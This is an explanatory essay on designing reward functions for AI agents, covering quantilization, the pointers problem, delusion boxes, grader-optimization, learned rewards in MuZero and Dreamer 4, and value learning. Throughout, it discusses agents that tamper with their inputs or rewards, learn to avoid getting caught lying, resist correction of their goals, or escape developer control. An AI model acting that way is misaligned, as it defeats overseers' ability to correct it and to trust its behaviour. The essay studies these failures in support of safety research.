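Training the reward function on human judgments doesn't necessarily help either. People judge a situation partly by what they expect it to lead to, but the standard training method assumes they judge only the rewards in the clip they see. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves and the data are unlimited, this method learns the value function instead of the reward. In the example with a 100-step average wait, the agent then gets stuck for any $M$ above about 1.01. The example is therefore an argument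 against optimizing any imperfect reward too hard, whether it was written by hand or learned.

### Optimizing less hard

If heavy optimization turns small errors into large ones, the agent could optimize less. Quantilization is one way to do this with a guarantee. In Demski and Garrabrant's account, the designers have a proxy $V$ for what they want, $U$, and they trust some probability distribution over actions. They don't need to know which actions the proxy misjudges, only that its average error under this distribution is below some number $c$. A quantilizer ranks the actions by $V$, keeps the top fraction $f$ of the distribution, and samples an action from that fraction in proportion to its probability.

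The expected overestimate is then at most $c/f$. In the worst case, the total error $c$ all falls in the fraction $f$ of the probability that the quantilizer keeps, where it averages $c/f$. If the proxy overrates typical actions by 0.05 on average, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% will overrate its choice by at most 0.5 in expectation. For the top 1%, the bound is 5. An agent that always takes the action the proxy rates highest in effect makes $f$ as small as possible, and the bound may then be too large to be useful.

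In the three-state example, the trusted distribution might be the behaviour of people doing the task. They would rarely spend thousands of steps at the instrumental goal, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to do so unless $f$ was tiny, even though that policy scores highest on the proxy.

The guarantee is only as good as the distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where designers would get one and how they would estimate $c$. They also worry that designers may keep lowering $f$, which appears to improve performance but increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Finally, a quantilizer has no reason to preserve its restraint when it improves itself or builds another agent.

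### Naming what people care about

In chess, the designers know exactly what to reward. As Van Roy notes, a player wants to win and cares about the queen only as far as it helps, so a rule for scoring the result is enough. The designers also chose how the program stores the board, so they can easily write code that recognizes checkmate.

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes points out that a reward function must end up as machine code, where there is no straightforward way to refer to common-sense concepts. A programmer who wants a household robot to be helpful has to choose some test for helpfulness, and in unusual cases the test will give the wrong answer. Human feedback could correct the test over time, but it is expensive, and people can't always judge whether an action was right, let alone whether the agent took it for the right reason.

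In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that human values depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world, meaning things that people infer rather than observe directly. Someone who wants a friend to be happy cares about the friend's state of mind, and smiles are only evidence of it. To reward the state of mind itself, designers need a pointer to it, meaning an expression that picks out the same thing in the agent's world model. But the agent learned that model itself, and the model may contain no single variable for happiness, or several that each partly fit.

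The agent and the person may not even divide up the world in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant compare a highly intelligent robot helping a person to an adult helping a toddler. The adult may see that the toddler's wishes rest on a picture of the world that makes no sense, or may get the toddler to seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions. The agent's own picture can also change. Byrnes imagines an AI whose goal is to do what its programmer wants, and that at first thinks of the programmer as a single rational agent. When it later learns that the programmer has contradictory wishes that depend on the context, it's no longer clear what the goal refers to, even though its wording hasn't changed.

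An agent that correctly locates value in human preferences can still go wrong if it can change those preferences. Suppose there is a drug that makes people want nothing except more of the drug. An agent that tries to satisfy preferences could give it to everyone. Demski and Garrabrant therefore look for "stable pointers" to value, which refer to what people care about without giving the agent an incentive to manipulate it.

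The most direct reply to these worries comes from Hibbard (2011), who proposes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that designers describe the thing they care about and let the agent look for a match in its learned world model. For example, the utility function might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, with John Smith identified by his name, address and some photographs. Hibbard thinks this could work for agents in the physical world because their designers know a good deal about it. But he assumes that a matching algorithm exists and doesn't discuss how it would work. If the description matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. A false match could be worse, because the agent would confidently pursue the wrong thing.

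Hibbard's later work, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, puts less weight on written descriptions. It cites a survey of the psychological literature that concludes people can't accurately write down their own values. Hibbard draws an analogy with machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of text did better than rules written by linguists. In his proposal, a first system watches people and learns a model of them, including their values, without acting in the world. A second system then acts, and it rates possible futures by asking the modelled people what they think of each one.

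The second system uses the values people have when it starts, not those they would have later, which removes its incentive to drug them. It also consults a fixed list of people, so it can't raise its score by creating new ones who are easy to please. This applies the idea of current-reward-function optimization to people's present values instead of the present code. The designers no longer write the reward function by hand, but they still write the procedure for finding it, and whether the system works depends on how accurate the learned model of people is.

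### Fooling the calculator through its sensors

Even a perfect rule for recognizing diamonds needs information about where the diamonds are. Everitt and colleagues use the term input tampering for cases where an agent corrupts this kind of information. In their example, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have reached its destination without going there, so it stops driving. Evaluating futures with the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because the tampering leaves the function itself intact.

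Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. On each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that shows whatever the agent likes.

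An agent that maximizes reward can have the box show a reward of 1, the maximum, on every step. Let $p$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1 - p)$, if we generously assume that the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

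$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure the box exists, or about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume the agent can become sure enough by exploring.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about an agent that applies a goal test to its observations instead of receiving a reward signal. This result matters more for Demski's recommendation, because such an agent holds its own utility function, as Dewey proposed. It will still use the box if faking the observations that satisfy the test takes fewer steps than reaching the goal. An agent built to predict its observations also uses the box, because the box can make them very easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent consistently avoids the box, because observations it has programmed itself teach it little about the outside world. Ring and Orseau present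 these results as arguments, not complete proofs.

Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions to solve this problem too. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs themselves, not about what he sees or hears of them. Similarly, an agent could infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of that model. Tampering with its observations would only make it less sure of the state.

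Hibbard tests this on a toy world with three true-or-false variables. They follow a fixed pattern, apart from a 1% chance on each step that one of them flips. The agent can see two of them, and it earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. If it doesn't, it can guess correctly every time, because the hidden variable copies the value that one of the visible ones had a step earlier. If it does, random flips gradually make its knowledge out of date and its expected score falls towards 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

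Hibbard acknowledges that his examples aren't a general proof. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without observing it, so it would have no incentive to keep its observations accurate. The method also requires an accurate model. Hibbard (2013) replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with bad models will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is a good answer for gross errors, but an agent can predict its observations very well and still have a utility function tied to the wrong part of its model.

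Everitt and Hutter add that a utility function based on the state of the world doesn't guarantee safety, because the state can include the agent's delusion. If the function measures the reward as it appears after the agent has tampered with it, the agent can maximize the function by fixing its apparent reward at 1. The function has to depend on the actual state of the world that the delusion hides.

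Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea under the name "belief-based rewards". They return to their grid of rocks and diamonds, but here the agent sees only four squares at a time. It can visit a special square to stick a picture of a diamond over part of its camera lens. If the reward depends on the latest image, the agent gets the most reward by covering the lens with these pictures and then visiting the goal area.

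A belief-based reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input instead of the image, and the agent can remember that it put the pictures on the lens. In this grid, the agent also has a reason to keep track of the real diamonds. Trying to add a fifth picture clears the lens, and the agent must know where the real diamonds are to predict what it would see then.

This solution works only if the agent's observations sometimes show whether it is making progress on the task, because otherwise its beliefs won't contain this information. The reward function must also read the beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores its confidence in two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and after more training stores the same opinion as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would now reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its world model from changing, much as an agent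 may resist correction of its reward function. Everitt and colleagues can remove this motive by having the agent plan as if its present model would stay in use. But somebody still has to solve the pointers problem by working out which numbers stand for diamonds.

A reward function can depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations. In principle, such a function can always work if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, because it could give reward only for acting in exactly that way. But designers who knew what the agent should do at every step could program it to do that.

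### Searching for plans that the calculator overrates

A planner with query access can score as many plans as its computer has time for, and it picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the calculator gives accurate scores of up to 8 to almost all plans, but mistakenly gives 100 to one plan in a million. A planner that looks at a hundred random plans has about one chance in ten thousand of finding one of these mistakes. A planner that looks at ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. This can happen even when the calculator and its inputs are intact. The diamond box, for example, might give an enormous score to a plan for filling the goal area with glass cut in some peculiar way.

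In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022), Alex Turner argued that the design is at fault, not just the particular calculator. An agent built to find plans that an evaluator rates highly has a reason to look for inputs that fool the evaluator, and it will get better at finding them as it becomes more intelligent. Turner calls this "grader-optimization". If such an agent is given a diamond evaluator, a plan that tricks the evaluator is a success, whereas an agent that wants diamonds would count a plan that tricks its own judgment as a failure, because the plan won't produce any. Turner therefore recommends trying to train agents that care about the diamonds, instead of trying to build an evaluator that can withstand an unlimited search. If he is right, giving the planner direct access to the calculator prevents one kind of cheating but makes it easier for the planner to find plans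 that fool the calculator.

One reply is that an agent that wants diamonds must still compare plans by how many diamonds it expects from each. If it always picks the plan that looks best, it too will favour plans that it overrates. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that human judgment could be trusted with proposals heavily optimized to appeal to it, and they expect the problem to remain even for a system whose judgments about values perfectly match a person's. Turner's distinction still affects what the agent does about its mistakes. An agent that wants diamonds has a reason to distrust and recheck a plan that looks too good, while an agent that wants a high rating does not.

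Designers could also try to build an evaluator that never makes a disastrous mistake, even if it makes many small ones. In the comments on *My AGI Threat Model*, Demski suggested that the value function's predictions should not just be good on average, but should never be catastrophically wrong, or should be so only with very low probability. Byrnes suggested that the agent could do nothing whenever an action had a negative expected value, and that a separate circuit could detect plans that resemble murder or deception or that might upset a lot of people. False alarms would make the agent less useful, but a single missed case could be a catastrophe. Byrnes described a circuit that "magically" misses nothing, but he didn't claim to know how to build one.

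Quantilization would limit the search instead. If one plan in a million under the trusted distribution gets the mistaken score of 100, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% will choose such a plan once in ten thousand times, while an agent that searches all the plans for the highest score will choose one every time. But the quantilizer will also usually miss unusual plans that really are excellent.

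Turner's alternative does not need an evaluator that nobody can fool, but its training process must make the agent care about diamonds rather than some other goal that fits the same rewards.

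## The case for an agent that learns to predict its reward

Demski's planner needs a reward calculator that it can run on imagined futures. A person pressing a button can't be used this way, and neither can many other calculators. A thermometer, for example, can't measure the temperature a room would have under some plan. If the reward depends on a three-hour laboratory test, somebody would have to carry out each plan before it could be tested, and testing a thousand plans one after another would take 125 days. In all these cases, the agent can still observe the rewards it receives and learn to predict others.

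Byrnes's definition of model-based reinforcement learning in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) includes the condition that the agent can't query the reward function about hypothetical cases and learns about it only by observing the rewards it gives. People are in the same position, as when someone expects a film to be boring the second time but enjoys it more than the first time.

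The pointers problem is a further obstacle, because imagined futures are made up of concepts that the world model has learned. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes considers a calculator that could judge any idea in the agent's world model. He thinks it would have to be a second artificial general intelligence that inspects the agent with tools for interpreting networks, and he doesn't assume that anyone can build it.

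Byrnes's case for learning starts from the expectation that designers won't have the right goal written in code that the planner can use. In a comment under *Reward Function Design*, he asks why designers who had such code wouldn't delete the reinforcement learning and put the goal straight into the planner, which is close to what Demski recommends.

### How MuZero learns its rewards

MuZero plans with rewards it has learned to predict. Schrittwieser and colleagues built it from three functions that they trained together. A representation function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy (a probability for each action).

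MuZero can follow a line of play without touching the game by applying the dynamics function again and again. Suppose its search tries three actions in an Atari game. The network predicts rewards of 0, 10 and 0, and a value of 50 for the state at the end. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, this line is worth

$$0 + 0.997 \times 10 + 0.997^2 \times 0 + 0.997^3 \times 50 \approx 59.5.$$

The search averages such estimates for each action and explores the promising actions more. It runs 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in board games.

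To train the network, the algorithm picks a position from a recorded game, feeds in the next five actions from the record, and compares the network's predictions with what happened. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the total error:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k) \right]$$

Each $\ell$ measures the mismatch between a target and a prediction $k$ steps ahead. The reward prediction $r$ should match the actual reward $u$. The value $v$ should match $z$, which is the final result in a board game. In Atari, $z$ is the discounted sum of the next few rewards and the search's estimate of the rest. The policy $p$ should match $\pi$, the policy produced by the search. The full formula also penalizes large parameters. The world model can drop any detail that doesn't help with these three predictions.

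MuZero matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although MuZero used a smaller network for each position. Its learned model also worked in longer searches than those it had trained on. In Go, MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but it still matched AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator, when both had 10 seconds. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this is because the learned model is less accurate there. MuZero still set a new record for the average score across 57 Atari games.

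The board games are a weak test of reward prediction because the only reward comes at the end and MuZero's search relies on predicted values even for finished games. Atari is a better test because many of its games award points throughout. But in all these games a program returned the exact score automatically, so MuZero had plenty of data to correct its predictions. The results show that an agent can plan very well with a learned reward, but not what happens when the agent could tamper with the program that calculates the reward.

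### Recent agents that learn the reward

Model-based agents still commonly learn their rewards. The survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) describes the normal procedure as learning approximations of both the world's dynamics and the reward function, then using them to evaluate imagined futures.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The researchers used event logs to mark where players had completed any of 20 tasks, treated each completion as a reward, and trained the network to predict these rewards. The agent then practised in imagined play generated by its world model. The reward predictor scored this play, and reinforcement learning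 used the scores to improve the policy. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond. In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%.

Hafner and colleagues chose to learn from recordings because running a half-trained policy on a physical robot is often impractical. It may be unsafe, somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt, and rewards are hard to provide in real time. But this choice in effect turns the reward predictor from a model of the reward function into a trained reward function. The predictor stays fixed while the policy improves, and it scores whatever the policy does in imagination. If it overrates some situation, no real reward arrives to correct it, so the policy learns to seek that situation. Hafner and colleagues limit how much the policy can exploit such errors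 by penalizing it for moving far from behaviour it learned from the recordings.

*AcceRL* (2026) describes a training system for models that turn images and instructions into actions, as in robot control. Its reward model estimates the probability of success from imagined video frames, and the agent's reward is the change in this estimate from one frame to the next. If the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward is 0.2, and if it then falls back to 0.3, the reward is -0.2, so the agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly making and undoing progress.

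The agent in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses several reward predictors and trains on their average. The amount they disagree is an estimate of how uncertain the predictions are. Averaging can cancel out mistakes the predictors make independently, but not mistakes they share.

### An agent and an editor

Byrnes explains what such an agent wants by dividing it into an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The demon stands for a simple learning algorithm that compares how much the agent desires something with the reward it brings. Suppose the agent has 10 points of desire for a new food, but eating it gives a reward of −5. The algorithm then reduces the desire to narrow the 15-point gap. If it closes a tenth of the gap each time, the desire falls to 8.5 after the first meal.

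The editor doesn't understand the world, the reward function or what the desires mean, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about when the reward arrived. The system as a whole can count as a reward maximizer, since the editor keeps pushing the desires towards the rewards, but the planner acts on its present desires.

In technical terms, these desires are the value function and the reward function model, and Byrnes explains why the agent needs both. Suppose an imagined rollout goes from a state valued at 10 to one valued at 3. If the reward function model predicts a reward of 7 for that step, the two values are consistent (ignoring discounting). If it predicts no reward, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The agent can find and fix such inconsistencies by thinking, but only the editor can make its desires match the rewards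 it actually gets.

Byrnes gave the same account in the comments on *My AGI Threat Model*, where Demski had warned that an agent that learns its reward lacks the protection of an observation-utility agent. Byrnes replied that his agent chooses between imagined futures using its current value function, which therefore serves as its utility function. External rewards occasionally change the value function. The agent could come to want the reward signal, he said, but it has no automatic incentive to seek it, just as some people are hedonists and others aren't.

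This reply depends on separating what the agent knows from what it wants. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning algorithms, one for the world model and one for desires. If someone tells him that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, his beliefs change but his desires don't. Similarly, a robot might learn from a manual that rewriting the diamond box would bring a huge reward. Its world model would then include that fact, but the robot wouldn't want to rewrite the box unless the algorithm for desires had attached value to doing so.

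A designer could still build a planner that maximizes its forecast of the reward signal, like the robot that chose to rewrite the box. One reader of Byrnes's 2021 post made this point while agreeing that reinforcement learning agents don't necessarily plan this way. Whether learning the reward leads to wireheading therefore depends on how the planner uses what the agent has learned.

Demski called the reply "perfectly reasonable" but thought the whole approach was a mess. He found it hard to see what evidence the agent could use to learn that the reward signal is not the goal, since any reward it receives also fits the hypothesis that the signal is the goal. He also suggested treating the value function as expected utility in the sense of Jeffrey and Bolker, whose decision theory assigns values directly to events. The agent could then value an event such as "I wind up in this situation" without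 an underlying utility function.

Byrnes doesn't recommend his design and calls it "just awful". He expects that the agent will, by default, sabotage the editor as soon as it can, and he sees no good way to check whether the editor has done its job. He studies the design because he thinks it could produce a powerful AI and people may build it. He also believes the human brain works roughly this way.

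### Weak and strong wireheading drives

An agent that understands its own workings can form desires about its reward signal. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, where it wants nothing else. He suspects that almost all people have only the weak drive, although he notes that pleasure may not be quite the same as the brain's reward signal.

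Byrnes expects something similar in AI because the editor assigns credit to whatever the agent is thinking about. Sometimes that will be the reward signal, but more often it will be food, a friend or a finished task. He gives three reasons why the signal may get little of the credit.

One is timing. If credit goes mainly to events just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself comes slightly too late.

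He calls another "finders keepers". The editor acts only when a reward differs from the prediction. A child learns early that candy is rewarding. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the same reward, but by then the thought of candy already predicts it, so there is no surprise and the brain signals get no credit. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone later added to the light.

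Byrnes's last reason is the learning algorithm's priors, or what it tends to assume before it has much evidence. These may lead it to attribute reward to simple sensory patterns, such as a sweet taste, more readily than to abstract ideas such as "the reward signal in my own hardware". He says he is still confused about how this works.

These arguments don't protect every design equally well. A robot that can see a person press its reward button sees a simple visual pattern just before the reward, so timing and priors both favour a desire for button presses. The "finders keepers" argument holds only while the old predictor remains accurate. If the robot bumps into the button and receives a reward without having done its task, the old predictor won't have predicted that reward, and the editor may attribute it to the bump. Byrnes doesn't think controlling a robot with a reward button is a good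 idea, but he doubts that the robot would necessarily try to grab the button.

As a safeguard, Byrnes suggests that designers find the concept of the reward signal in the agent's world model and fix its desirability at neutral, though he doesn't know how to do this. He also hopes that a cautious design would prevent a catastrophe if the agent had only a weak drive for reward, since the agent would weigh the reward against its other desires.

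### How learned desires depart from the reward

An agent that avoids wireheading may still learn the wrong desires. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes gives several ways this could happen.

Many value functions fit the same history of rewards. If people punish an AI whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. Both goals fit the past rewards equally well, but they lead to opposite behaviour when nobody can check.

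Credit assignment can also identify the wrong cause. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was falling in love, when she was actually coming down with the flu. The agent has no reason of its own to avoid such mistakes, because its desires come from credit assignment.

An agent that learns its desires can also confuse means with ends, the error that Marklund and colleagues studied. Byrnes doubts that even the human brain clearly separates what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means to something else. An AI with the same flaw, built to do what its programmer wants, might notice that he wants to stop climate change and adopt this as a goal of its own. It would then keep pursuing the goal even if he changed his mind.

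Desires may also conflict. A person who wants both candy and good health can wait until he isn't hungry, then throw out all the candy in the house. He acts on one desire while it is stronger, to keep himself from acting on the other later. Similarly, an AI designed to have a balance of motives may act on one of them to eliminate the rest, and its designers may be unable to predict which one will remain. A reward function with a single consistent aim might not prevent this, because the aim could correspond to several competing concepts in the agent's world model.

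Even desires that work well can change meaning when the agent's concepts change. Byrnes imagines an AI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years and has earned increasing freedom. Then it reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced of panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. When it applies its old values to this new picture, it may no longer value human lives above those of ants.

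Finally, the agent may protect its present desires from the editor, as people do when they leave their phone across the room to avoid the temptation to look at it. Everitt and colleagues found the same resistance to correction in agents that judge the future by their current reward function. Byrnes thinks an agent would resist by default, but not inevitably. Few people would mind if their favourite ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but most would mind if they gradually stopped loving their children. An AI could likewise come to accept the editor, or even to value its work. Byrnes says that designers with good enough interpretability tools might find the agent's concept of "the editor continuing undisturbed" and make it extremely desirable.

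An agent that keeps learning will correct some of these errors. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that people who study language models worry too much about how learned goals carry over to new situations, because they picture a system that stops learning before its release. In his design, the reward function updates the value function as soon as the agent tries something new. But he says the update comes too late if the action is irreversible, such as permanently editing its reward function or sending a copy of itself out of its developers' control. The update also never comes if the agent deliberately avoids the experience that would change its desires.

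Addictive drugs illustrate the second exception. The drug would score highly on the brain's reward function, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. Some go further and change how rewarding the drug would be. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This seems admirable because we sympathize with the person. But to a programmer who wrote the reward function, the agent has overruled the reward and altered it to suit its own desires.

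### Updating too little and too much

More training brings the agent's desires closer to the reward function, but the reward function has errors too. If human approval is part of the reward, a sufficiently well-trained agent might kidnap people's families to make them approve. Byrnes presents this as a dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, because too little training leaves the agent with desires its designers never intended, while too much teaches it to exploit every flaw in the reward function, including any opportunity for wireheading.

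The "finders keepers" effect protects the agent only because the editor leaves some desires unchanged. With enough varied experience, the agent would learn that tampering also brings reward, which would make its predictions of reward more accurate but also more dangerous. Demski's planner has no motive to rewrite its calculator, but it acts fully on the calculator's other errors from the start.

One compromise is to stop updating the desires after a while and let only the world model keep learning, but this could preserve the wrong desires. Statisticians also stop training early, to keep a model from fitting random noise in its data. They assume the model learns the real pattern first, and Byrnes doubts that this holds for desires. "Don't mislead people" isn't obviously simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what others believe. He expects the agent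 to learn the second one first, because people show their annoyance when they catch a lie.

Designers could intervene more selectively. They might find the concept of human flourishing in the agent's world model, make it very desirable, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. Byrnes proposed a plan of this kind in 2023 but has become more pessimistic about it. A concept such as flourishing is a loose collection of associations, which can conflict in new situations. He gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up his faith, which fits some of our ideas about helping people but goes against others.

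People handle strange cases by thinking about them from different angles and noticing how they feel. Byrnes argues that this makes "human flourishing" seem like a more reliable guide than it is. The phrase partly means "good", so people draw on all their moral instincts when they apply it to a strange case. An AI that has only the concept can't draw on those instincts.

One commenter objected that language models such as Claude already reason in detail about unusual moral cases, using intuitions from their training text and from feedback. Byrnes had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he argues that even strange science-fiction scenarios aren't really new to a language model, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. The real test, in his view, would be a world as different from ours as ours is from ancient Egypt.

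Too little updating also makes an agent harder to predict. If the agent locks in its desires, they will depend on the order in which it learned them, its training environment and perhaps chance. With a thoroughly updated agent, designers can at least study the reward function and work out which strategies would score well. Byrnes considers this the smaller problem, and he has no solution to the dilemma as a whole.

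### Partly grounded rewards

Byrnes looks to the brain for a reward system that avoids the worst of both errors. In his hypothesis, several brain areas learn to predict what a plan would do to the body, for example that it would make the person tense up, laugh or eat salt. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which are evolutionarily old, then combine these predictions using a fairly simple rule that depends on the body's current needs.

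Suppose someone thinks of eating a salty cracker. A learned predictor predicts that the plan involves salt, and if the body is short of salt, the brainstem rewards the thought. This prediction comes from the world model and could be wrong, but the information about the shortage comes directly from the body. Byrnes therefore calls the reward partially grounded. When the need changes, the same plan immediately becomes more or less attractive, so the person doesn't have to learn by trial and error that salt is good only when the body lacks it.

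He suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Such an agent would need many reward signals per second, and human judgments are too rare and expensive to supply them. A trained reward function can supply enough signals, but they depend entirely on what the function has learned. A partly grounded reward would combine learned predictions with direct information. Designers could inspect the separate predictions and redirect the agent immediately by changing the rule that combines them.

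This would give the planner some of the direct access Demski wanted. The planner could apply a hand-written rule to any imagined plan, because its own learned predictors would supply the inputs. But the predictors would have to represent the right things, so the pointers problem would remain. Byrnes has no specific proposal for what they should predict.

The brain can also produce rewards in response to thoughts alone. *Reward Function Design* considers a person who sees a large spider and closes her eyes. She still feels bad because a learned predictor responds to the thought of the nearby spider and triggers a real negative reward. If the spider were unpleasant only when seen, she would feel better straight away and would learn that hidden spiders are harmless.

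In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes treats compassion as a similar example of selective updating, with learning switched off in the situations that would corrupt it. He thinks the brain learns to recognize other people's suffering while it can see or hear them. When nobody is there, the learned response still operates but stops updating. This may explain why most people don't learn to betray their friends as soon as the friends are out of sight. An AI whose reward depends only on visible behaviour lacks this protection, so each time it benefits from breaking a rule undetected, it learns to do so again.

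Byrnes doesn't claim that rewarding thoughts is enough to make an AI safe. Curiosity also depends on what an agent is thinking, and he expects curiosity to make misalignment worse. The commenter who brought up Claude also questioned the human example. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves, saw their suffering every day and rarely objected. The commenter attributes much of modern compassion to culture and explicit reasoning, which people learn as facts and ideas before they come to feel them. If that is right, copying the brain's reward system would reproduce only part of what makes people care about each other, and desires depend on the world model more than Byrnes's division between the agent and its editor suggests.

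## The case for treating rewards as evidence about an unknown goal

An agent with a fixed reward function acts on that function's errors from the start, while an agent that learns what to want from its rewards acquires errors as it learns. A compromise is to have the agent treat rewards as evidence about what its goal should be. It starts with many candidate utility functions and a probability that each is the right one. It revises these probabilities when it receives a reward, gets an answer to a question or observes what people do.

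An agent that treats rewards as evidence about an unknown goal could find out that its reward function is wrong. Suppose a box meant to reward a robot for fetching a diamond rewards it for fetching glass by mistake. If the robot treats the box's rewards as evidence of what its designers want, a designer who tells it to fetch the diamond gives it a reason to put down the glass.

### Dewey's value learners

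Dewey proposed this design in *Learning What to Value*. In the notation used for his other agents, a value learner chooses its action as follows:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

The agent scores each complete history $h$ with every candidate utility function $U$. It weights each score by $P(U \mid h)$, the probability that $U$ is right given that history. If one candidate has probability one from the start, the formula reduces to the one for an observation-utility agent.

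The designers supply the candidate goals and the rule $P(U \mid h)$, which determines what counts as evidence. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot does well. A robot that maximizes predicted reward values a future by the number of presses in it. A value learner considers what those presses would reveal about the person's wishes. If the value learner pressed the button itself, a sensible rule would treat that press as uninformative, so the value learner would gain nothing from it.

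The formula uses the probabilities the agent would have at the end of a history, not its present ones. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's design, illustrates why with a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone believes its customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can check for a small penalty. If it judges futures by its present probabilities, both destinations are equally good, so checking seems wasteful. It has a reason to check only if it judges each future by what it would know by then.

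The same post points out that the inner sum in Dewey's formula depends only on $h$, so it is itself a utility function over histories. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility agent with a complicated utility function. It gains nothing by rewriting its rule for weighing evidence, but if the designers got that rule wrong, it will exploit the error.

### A written reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a rule for weighing one kind of evidence, a handwritten reward function. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She writes a reward function and tests it on lawns and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which is new to its terrain detector. The detector's output is meaningless, so the reward for crossing the lava is arbitrary, and the robot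 may drive into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The robot can reason backwards from this to what Alice wanted:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the list of weights Alice gave to features such as grass and dirt, $w$ is a candidate for the weights she meant, and $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she tested in. The list $\tilde{\phi}$ records how much of each feature the robot encounters there when it follows her reward function, so $w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}$ is that behaviour's score under the candidate weights. $P(w)$ is the robot's prior, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Dividing by $\tilde{Z}(w)$ stops a candidate from gaining probability just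 because it gives every route a high score.

Alice's test environment contained no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the fraction. The robot learns a good deal from Alice's penalty for grass, but if the terrains are independent in its prior, her failure to mention lava doesn't change its beliefs about lava.

Uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the score, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes eight steps. If the robot thinks the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the direct route has an expected score of −4 and the detour −8, so a robot that maximizes the expected score drives through the lava. But the direct route scores −14 in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine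 their inference with risk-averse planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as maximizing the worst-case reward of each state or of the whole route, or comparing states with a known baseline.

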